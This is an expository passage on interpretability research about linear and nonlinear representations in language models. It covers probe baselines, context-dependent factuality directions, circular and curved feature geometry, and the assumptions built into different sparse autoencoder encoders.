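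"Linear" can mean that a single readout classifies a concept or that a single displacement changes it, and the results seem to conflict only if these meanings are treated as one. In the example with negations, the displacements from false to true are $(2, 2a)$ and $(2, -2a)$, which are perpendicular when $a = 1$, so there is no common displacement. Yet the single readout $(1, 0)$ classifies everything correctly. Joint training similarly supports a shared readout for truth, while the poor transfer counts against one displacement that turns any false statement into a true one. The joint probes don't establish that the model itself uses the shared readout.

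### What a probe score is worth

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites an early result, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), among the evidence that models represent latitude, longitude, and years of birth and death along single directions. If so, location as a whole would occupy a plane, with one direction for each coordinate.

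The difficulty with such results is that a place name already gives away part of the answer. A probe could learn that names beginning with "Saint-" are often in France, and so predict coordinates fairly well from spelling alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the whole input:

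$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The correction can change a conclusion. In small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the answer, not because the representation got worse. The network recovered about the same share of that information as before.

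The same paper re-tests four well-known probing claims about language models, on geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and user demographics. It compares the probes' scores with a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the claims hold, but the text largely explains the results behind others. Even a score far above the floor doesn't show that later layers use the information.

### Directions that move

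A probe can also stop working within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a set of yes/no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe to tell the factual answer from the other. For a set of questions $q$ with factual answers $a^+$ and non-factual answers $a^-$, they calculated

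$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score the wrong answers higher.

The margin became negative when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. Perhaps the probe had learned which answer the prompt called for, which is normally the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, still labelling the factual answers as factual, to find a direction that the reversal wouldn't affect.

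The new direction also failed in replays of two written conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one about chakras in which the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed about the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a debate where the model played both sides, the margin switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, as did the conversations on the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

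The representation of factuality may not be what moved. The direction might always have represented something like "the answer that fits the current speaker", which would agree with factuality until the speaker started to make odd claims. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation of this kind. They used extra training data to rule out its simplest version, but only for the opposite-day prompt. Either way, factual and non-factual answers can be linearly separable at each point in the conversation. But the assumption that a direction keeps one meaning in every context fails, and researchers also rely on it when they give an atom of a sparse autoencoder a fixed label.

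The probes read the vectors after the answer appeared in the text, so these experiments can't show whether the directions influence the answers. In separate steering experiments at earlier positions, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Further training can also rotate a concept's direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the claim that a single direction separates reasoning from factual recall. Another method uses this direction as a fixed reference during reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version that had received reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the original model, one direction separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 recall questions with an AUROC of 1.00, as good as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. The later model could be probed just as accurately,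 but the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

The evidence that the direction rotated is stronger than the evidence that it represents reasoning. A classifier based only on which words occurred had an AUROC of 0.991 on the same questions, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. The rotation result also comes from one small model, and any other difference between the two versions would be measured as rotation too. Still, this comparison is the kind of check that Yao and colleagues ask for before anyone treats an angle as more than a property of one training run.

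### Concepts that need more than one direction

Truth has two values, and latitude has a simple scale. Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that don't fit on any single line. They define a feature with $k$ dimensions as a function that gives each relevant input a vector of $k$ numbers. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift these vectors so that the coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

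- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The data is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them.

A feature with several dimensions can sometimes be split into simpler features. Location could be split into latitude and longitude, if knowing one didn't help us predict the other. Dog breed could be split into one feature per breed, if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time. A feature is irreducible if it can't be split in either of these ways.

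A circle with points all the way around it is irreducible. Its coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, aren't independent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, and no line contains more than two of the points. With only seven points, though, a line through two of them covers 2/7 of the data, so the days of the week would count as a mixture under the strict definition. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the feature's two parts, $a$ and $b$, over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits in a narrow band around a line. Irreducible features should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

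Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty favours having many atoms around a circle, so that each point needs few of them. Two atoms could span the plane, but both would have to be active for most points. Neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, so we can find them by grouping atoms with high cosine similarity. For each group, the researchers rebuilt the activation vectors from that group's atoms alone and examined the result by eye and with the two measures.

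In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured intensity. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone whose radius grows with intensity. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a combined score from the two measures ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples. There may be few to find, the others may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may have missed them.

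### Does the model use the circle?

To test this, they gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The number of correct answers was:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles too. Whatever its circles are for, it can't use them for this arithmetic.

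In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activation vector at the name of a day, such as "Monday", to a point on a circle, $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7, \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then replaced this point with another day's point and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one from a prompt about that day.

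They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the model uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" also landed on the expected sides of Monday, between it and the neighbouring days, so the circle doesn't seem to be just seven unrelated points.

Setting the rest of the vector to its average makes the result easier to interpret, but the experiment then shows only that the circle is enough to determine the day when no other part of the vector carries conflicting information. Engels and colleagues expected the other parts to interfere if left unchanged, perhaps because the model also stores the day elsewhere.

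The circle found with the SAE worked better at a different layer than the circle from the trained probe did. At layer 8 of Mistral, where both were fitted, the SAE's circle was slightly less effective. It changed the difference between the logits of the two answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the probe's (lower is better). But when the same circles were used at layer 6, the SAE's gave −2.32 and the probe's gave 0.03. The probe may have relied on details specific to layer 8.

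If the concept is "day of the week", the circle contradicts the claim that each concept has one direction. If Monday is at (1, 0), moving to Tuesday adds about (−0.38, 0.78), whereas moving from Thursday to Friday adds about (0, −0.87). The seven "one day later" steps add up to zero, so the standard method of averaging differences would give no steering vector, and moving one day later requires a rotation instead.

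Yet every separate day still has a linear readout. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold at 0.8 picks out Monday. Someone who trained seven yes/no probes would see seven successful directions and might never notice the circle. The claim that a concept has a flat subspace also survives, since the circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues adapt the sparse-sum claim accordingly, to

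$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in its own small subspace. The subspaces, like the directions in ordinary superposition, are nearly perpendicular.

### Counting characters on a curve

A linear probe can predict a concept very accurately even when the model doesn't represent that concept along a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" doesn't.

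A linear probe on the activation vectors after layer 1 predicts the number of characters with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, its typical error would be about 5 characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each possible count, also has a typical error of 5. The linear probe's accuracy therefore gives no reason to think that a straight line is the wrong description.

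But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count, the 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Both findings can be true, as they are for a spiral staircase. Height rises steadily with every step even though the steps also go round, so a probe that measured only height would predict the step number well but miss the turning.

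The turning affects the model's predictions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another changes the count the model represents. In the "aluminum" example, doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

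To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. The attention score is a dot product,

$$\text{score} = (W_Q\,x_i) \cdot (W_K\,y_k),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_k$ are the activation vectors for the count and the width. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are most similar when $i = k$, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After the head's two matrices have been applied, the cosine is close to 1, and the best match is where the count is slightly below the width. The head has turned one curve against the other so that it attends to the earlier line break just before the current line is full.

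Suppose the character count and the line width both lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and $W_Q$ turns the count forward by 20 degrees. With a count of 40 and a width of 50, both angles are 100 degrees and the score is 1. With a count of 20, the angles are 60 and 100 degrees, so the score falls to 0.77. A count of 80 and a width of 90 also give a score of 1, so the same rotation detects "10 characters left" at any width.

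If each quantity had a single direction, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 40 with a width of 50 would give 2,000 with 10 characters remaining, while a count of 30 with a width of 90 would give 2,700 with 60 remaining, so no threshold on the score could detect the end of a line. In the real model, the extra dimensions add bends to the curve, which make nearby counts easier to tell apart. Keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require some very long vectors, which the model's normalisation steps would shrink.

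One head isn't precise enough to separate all the values. The first of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but others use different rotations, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates every value. The curve for the count itself is also a sum of outputs from heads in the first layer, each of which writes along nearly a single direction.

Near the end of the model, the geometry is simpler. The number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. When Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for every combination of the two, a flat boundary separated the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A quantity can therefore look like a direction or a curve depending on which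 computation the model is about to carry out.

Like the days of the week, the character count requires a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single direction. The count can be read out linearly, but that readout would explain the mechanism poorly because it ignores the parts of the curve that the attention heads depend on.

### Storing order by magnitude

The circle and the counting curve lie in subspaces that we can study separately from other concepts. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case where that isn't possible. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep everything they need in a single vector.

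The smallest networks learned to store every token in the same space, with a different magnitude for each position. Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

$$1\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) + 0.01\,(1, 0) = (1.01,\; 0.1).$$

The first coordinate is much larger, so the first token is A. After producing A, the network subtracts (1, 0) from the vector, leaving (0.01, 0.1). The second coordinate is now larger, so the next token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the final token is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network can reach an inner layer only by peeling off the outer ones.

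No linear probe can recover the second token from the full vector. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so a linear probe can only apply a threshold to their difference. The first coordinate minus the second is 1.11, 1.09, −0.89 or −0.91 when the second token is A, depending on the other tokens, and 0.91, 0.89, −1.09 or −1.11 when it is B. The two sets alternate in pairs along the number line, so no threshold separates them.

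To test whether real networks work this way, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector per token and a scale for each position, then replaced a token by adding the scaled difference between the new and old vectors. They compared this with replacing a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions for networks of different sizes:

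| What they changed | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| The token vector at the position's scale | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

Only the last method worked in the 64-dimensional network. Probes trained to read the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear ones, also failed on it, while probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded. The gates, which control how much of each new token enters the vector, gradually closed in all dimensions together. In the largest network, the gates closed at different times in different dimensions, which gave each position its own subspace.

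But changing the scaled token vectors also works 94% of the time in that largest network, where the linear subspaces explain the behaviour completely. Csordás and colleagues think the fitted scales can imitate how the network's gates close. So a successful intervention doesn't prove that the network uses the code we had in mind, because two different descriptions can predict nearly the same effects.

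If a concept is the token at a particular position, magnitude-based storage contradicts both "one concept, one direction" and "one concept, one flat subspace", because all positions share the same space and the second token has no separate part of it. Some linear claims still hold. In the example, changing the second token from B to A always adds (0.1, −0.1), and the vector is still a weighted sum of token vectors, but there is no linear way to read the weights.

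Csordás and colleagues haven't tested transformers, but they suspect that transformers could develop such codes too, because they compress so many concepts into the residual stream. Transformers have less need of such a code for word order, at least, because attention can look up each earlier token at its own position.

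## What does each kind of sparse autoencoder assume about concepts?

Concepts in trained networks take several shapes. Whether a sparse autoencoder latent can match a given concept depends on the regions of activation space where a single latent can be active, and those regions depend on the encoder's nonlinearity.

### Three ways to choose the active latents

The encoder computes pre-activations, $v_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and then applies a nonlinearity. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation. Many small positive values can remain, so the result may not be very sparse (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, with $k$ fixed in advance, and sets any negative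 ones among them to zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes TopK as the most popular choice at present.

The earlier dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows the difference. Suppose the encoder simply takes the dot product with each atom:

| Activation vector | Pre-activations | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 4.5 | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
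| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| (6, 8) | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | 3, 1, 2.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

TopK with $k = 1$ rebuilds the first two vectors exactly, because it keeps only the latent with the largest pre-activation. But (3, 1) needs two atoms, so TopK can only return (3, 0). JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a fixed threshold, so doubling the activation vector pushes the two unwanted latents back above it. Training the encoder weights would remove some of these errors, but it wouldn't change how each nonlinearity selects latents.

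### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues describe these nonlinearities with one operation. The projection of a list $v$ onto a set $S$ is the point of $S$ closest to it:

$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2.$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all lists without negative entries. The closest such list to (3, −2) is (3, 0), which is also what ReLU gives. For TopK, the lists in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU is a combination of two projections,

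$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - \theta) + \theta\, H(v - \theta),$$

where $H$ turns positive numbers into 1 and negative ones into 0. Apart from a shift by 1/2, $H$ is the projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which are the corners of a cube.

Training an SAE is then an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

$$\min_{D,\,W,\,b_e}\ \sum_x \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z) \quad \text{where} \quad z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert W^\top x + b_e - \pi \rVert^2.$$

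The outer problem is dictionary learning, and the inner one is the encoder. Ordinary dictionary learning allows any non-negative $z$ for each $x$, while an SAE is limited to the $z$ its encoder produces. Two SAEs with different encoders therefore solve different problems, even with the same data and loss.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the same nonlinearities from the penalty instead. They start with all latents at zero and take one step that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives the dot products of the atoms with $x - b$. They then adjust the resulting list $v$ for the penalty by minimising

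$$\tfrac12 \lVert z - v \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z \ge 0.$$

If $R$ is the sum of the latents, the solution subtracts $\lambda$ from each pre-activation $v_i$ and replaces negative results with zero, which is a shifted ReLU. If $R$ counts the active latents, keeping $v_i$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and setting it to zero adds $v_i^2/2$, so the solution is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A hard limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK. With $\lambda = 2$, the sum penalty reduces a pre-activation of 5 to 3, while the count penalty leaves it at 5 because it is above the threshold of 2. Zhu and colleagues think JumpReLU and TopK tend to outperform ReLU because they are more closely linked to the number of active latents.

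In this derivation, an encoder performs a single step of a search that normally takes many, so it can only approximate the best sparse code.

### Where each latent can be active

The receptive field of a latent is the region of activation space in which it is active. For ReLU, this is the half-space where $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. For JumpReLU, it is the half-space where $w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i$, so only the boundary moves.

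With TopK, a latent's receptive field also depends on the other latents. Leave out the constants $b_i$ and consider the points where a particular set $M$ of $k$ latents is active. These points satisfy

$$w_m \cdot x \ge w_q \cdot x \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } M \text{ and every } q \text{ outside it}.$$

Each comparison gives a half-space with a boundary through the origin. With $s$ latents there are $k(s-k)$ comparisons, and their half-spaces intersect in a hyperpyramid, a wedge with its tip at the origin that widens without end. A latent can belong to many sets $M$, so its receptive field is a union of such wedges. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number doesn't change the order of the dot products, so only the direction of $x$ affects which latents are selected. Most implementations subtract a fixed vector from $x$ first, which moves the tip of every wedge to that vector.

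For a latent to be active on one concept and nothing else, its receptive field has to contain that concept's activation vectors and exclude all the others. Hindupur and colleagues use this requirement to work out what each encoder assumes:

| Encoder | Receptive field | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | A hyperplane separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Union of hyperpyramids | Concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |

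TopK assumes that concepts have equal dimensions because it allows each concept the same number of latents, $k$. A concept whose activation vectors fill 50 dimensions needs more latents than one whose vectors lie along a line. Hindupur and colleagues call the correspondence between encoders and arrangements of concepts a duality, because we can either derive an assumption from an encoder or design an encoder to suit what we know about the concepts.

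### Two concepts on one ray

Suppose the activation vectors of concept A lie at distance 1 from the origin along some direction $u$, and those of concept B at distance 3 along the same direction. A ReLU latent has a pre-activation of

$$r\,(w \cdot u) + b$$

at distance $r$. If the latent is inactive at the origin, $b$ can't be positive. If it is also active on A, then $w \cdot u + b > 0$, so $w \cdot u$ must be positive. The pre-activation therefore increases with distance, and the latent is active on B as well. JumpReLU has the same problem.

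B can have its own latent, for example one with pre-activation $r - 2$. A latent with pre-activation $2 - r$ is active on A and not on B, but it is also active at the origin and everywhere on the opposite side of it. If the origin means that neither concept is present, this latent doesn't detect A.

TopK can't separate the two concepts either if the tip of the wedges is at the origin. A and B have the same direction, so the same latents are active on both. Moving the tip away from the ray would put A and B in different directions from the tip, but all latents in the SAE must share one tip.

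### Clusters that break the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which each concept is a cluster of points. They first placed six clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with their centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner three. Any half-space that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one corner, so no half-space can isolate an inner cluster.

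They trained SAEs with 128 latents and scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present). F1 is 1 only if both are perfect. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but none that scored above 0.5 for an inner one.

A half-space that faces an inner cluster directly also includes the two outer clusters beside it. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5, the same as the best observed score. Turning it 30 degrees towards one of these outer clusters excludes the other and raises the F1 to about 0.67. The geometry rules out a perfect latent, but training must be part of the reason that no latent scored above 0.5.

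TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster. The angular assumption can't explain this, since the clusters were 60 degrees apart. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the quality of individual TopK latents varies a lot. They also found that at low sparsity TopK could represent all the data with just two latents as perpendicular axes. The smallest $k$ they tried was 4, which is more than the two dimensions of the data, so the limit did little to make TopK separate the clusters.

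All the SAEs reached similar reconstruction errors, but their latents matched the clusters to very different degrees. Hindupur and colleagues therefore argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work, that plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, doesn't show how well they find concepts.

A second experiment tested the assumption that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, each with the same total variance. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. TopK used the same number for every cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

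This result is less precise than it sounds because the values of $k$ were powers of two and each dimension is two less than a power of two. For the 62-dimensional cluster, $k = 32$ failed and $k = 64$ worked, so the number of latents needed could be anywhere in between. In principle, 32 could have been enough. If a point has 62 independent Gaussian coordinates, the 32 with the largest absolute values account for about 93% of its squared length on average. A TopK encoder could select exactly these if the dictionary had two opposite atoms for each coordinate. The 512 latents left enough room for that, but training evidently didn't produce such a dictionary.

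The method doesn't need a fixed $k$ for every input either. BatchTopK, a variant by Bussmann and colleagues, fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so some inputs can use more than others.

### An encoder based on distance

To handle both kinds of data, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation vector to every prototype and computes

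$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax maps its input to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Unlike softmax, it can return exact zeros, and the number of nonzero entries can vary. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the encoder favours the nearest prototypes.

Suppose the prototypes lie on the ray at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the origin, and $\lambda = 1$. An activation vector at distance 1 gives latents (0, 1, 0), and one at distance 3 gives (0, 0, 1). At distance 1.9, the squared distances to the prototypes are 3.61, 0.81 and 1.21, and the latents are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The middle latent is active only between 0 and 2.25, so it detects A without detecting B. Both boundaries depend on the other prototypes. Without the prototype at 0, the middle latent would stay active at the origin and beyond it.

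SpaDE is closer to a ReLU encoder than its formula suggests. Every squared distance contains the term $\lVert x \rVert^2$, which cancels when the latents compete. What remains is

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(2\lambda\,(w_i - \bar w)\cdot x - \lambda\big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - \overline{\lVert w \rVert^2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{|M|}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of active latents and the bars denote averages over their prototypes. As long as $M$ stays the same, this is an ordinary ReLU encoder, but with weights measured from the centre of the nearby prototypes. Each receptive field is a union of polytopes near the latent's prototype. The training penalty, $\sum_i z_i \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2$, also pulls active prototypes towards the data.

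SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 for both the inner and the outer clusters. In the second experiment, one setting of SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions. However, SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. It can also make latents too specific, as it did for one cluster in the plane, where the latents fell into two groups.

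### The same encoders on trained networks

Hindupur and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar. The activation vectors formed clusters by part of speech. These clusters had different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different $k$ for each to reduce the error to 5% of the variance. The best SpaDE latents had an F1 of 1 for the parts of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. They searched for the best settings for the other designs but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters, so tuning didn't give SpaDE an advantage.

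The last test used DINOv2, an image model, and pictures from ten classes. SpaDE again had the latents that best matched the classes, with an F1 of 1 for tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. Its latents also picked out parts of images, such as dogs' ears and fishes' fins. A latent for dogs' ears can be useful and still have a low F1 for "English springer", because it is inactive on the rest of the dog, so the class scores don't measure everything we want from a dictionary. The SAEs had only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activation vectors, while SAEs for language models usually have many more latents than dimensions, so the test is weak evidence about SAEs for language models.

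SpaDE didn't perform best in a later comparison. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for illegal moves in the activation vectors of a transformer trained on Othello games. Their detector measures how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next and compares this with legal games. It had an AUROC of about 0.68. They then measured the distances between lists of latents instead, using eight kinds of SAE, including SpaDE. A gated SAE, which determines separately whether a latent is active and how large it is, did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Two of the three researchers had helped to design SpaDE, so they had no obvious reason to favour another SAE. The detector uses the whole list of latents, so it doesn't test whether any single latent matches a concept.

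### Clusters or sums?

The argument about receptive fields applies to one latent at a time. Suppose two ReLU latents on the ray have pre-activations $r - 0.5$ and $r - 2$. Their values are (0.5, 0) for A and (2.5, 1) for B. We can identify A by checking that only the first latent is active, or by using a linear probe that subtracts three times the second latent from the first, which gives 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The SAE still represents the concept, but across two latents, so a researcher who labels latents one by one could miss it. This is a practical problem, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that an SAE determines what can be seen at all.

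A more serious limitation is that the experiments use mutually exclusive concepts. A point belongs to one cluster, a word to one part of speech, and a picture to one class. But the hypothesis behind SAEs concerns sums of concepts that can be present together, such as French, past tense and cooking. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their argument about assumptions to hold for overlapping concepts, but say the latents might then occur together in different patterns.

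Half-spaces work well for concepts whose vectors add together. If French always adds the same vector and interference is small, French texts lie on one side of a hyperplane, whatever their topic. But superposition can cause enough interference that French and non-French texts overlap, even when every concept has a direction. Hindupur and colleagues are therefore right that linear directions don't guarantee linear separability, but the inner clusters aren't an example of this, because they aren't sums of separate concepts.

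SpaDE handles sums less well. Suppose each concept adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and SpaDE has a prototype at the tip of each vector and one at the origin, with $\lambda = 1$. The French latent is 1 on a text whose only concept is French. On a text with French and two other concepts, all three latents are 1/3. French contributes the same vector to both texts, but its latent is smaller in the second because the latents have to add up to 1.

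Hindupur and colleagues prove that we can rescale any data made of sparse sums so that suitable coefficients add up to 1, if we add an atom of length zero to take up the remainder. The proof doesn't show that SpaDE's encoder will compute these coefficients.

Which assumption is better depends on what activation vectors are like. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) introduced measures of how well a sparse sum describes a set of vectors. Activations from several language models fitted such sums significantly better than control data did, and they appeared sparsest in the first and last layers. This somewhat supports the usual SAEs, but it doesn't rule out clusters, because each vector in a tight cluster is also close to a sparse sum, with the cluster's centre as its one active atom. A model could also have both, for example with a cluster for each part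 of speech and topic vectors added to the cluster's centre.

### Latents that can't be negative

Most SAEs share other assumptions, whichever of these nonlinearities they use. They treat each token and each latent separately, and they require latents to be zero or positive, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes. Latents can't be negative because a concept should add something to the activation vector when it is present and nothing when it is absent. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find where two language models perform differently, adopts ReLU for this reason.

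Zhu and colleagues object that many concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If $d$ points from male to female, one atom could represent both with coefficients of opposite sign. An SAE whose latents can't be negative needs a second atom close to $-d$ to represent both. Nelson and colleagues add that a dictionary of such pairs has only half as many distinct directions as atoms.

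Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For pre-activations (2, −5, 1) and $k = 1$, TopK gives (2, 0, 0) and AbsTopK gives (0, −5, 0). In the derivation from penalties, limiting the number of active latents without requiring them to be positive gives AbsTopK. One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word.

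They compared the designs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction errors at most sparsity levels. They also steered the two larger models to refuse harmful requests and measured refusals with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU, where higher is better for both:

| Model and layer | Measure | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of averages |
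|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

The method in the last column uses labelled examples with and without the concept. AbsTopK did better than the other two SAEs on both measures, here and at one other layer of each model, but some margins were below one point. It came close to the labelled method, which produced slightly more refusals in three of the four settings.

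Allowing latents to be negative assumes that opposite directions represent two ends of one concept. In the toy models of superposition, however, networks often stored two unrelated concepts in opposite directions to save space. A signed latent would combine these into one concept, whereas two non-negative latents would keep them separate. The geometry is the same whether the opposite directions represent male and female or two topics that rarely occur together, so we would have to look at the texts that activate the latent or the effects of steering to tell which.

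### The metric in the loss

The reconstruction error is a squared Euclidean length, so using it assumes one particular way of measuring distances. The amounts in a sparse sum stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates $A$, but the error vector changes from $h - \hat h$ to $A(h - \hat h)$. Yao and colleagues show that the error vector's length stays the same for all possible errors only if $A$ is a rotation or a reflection.

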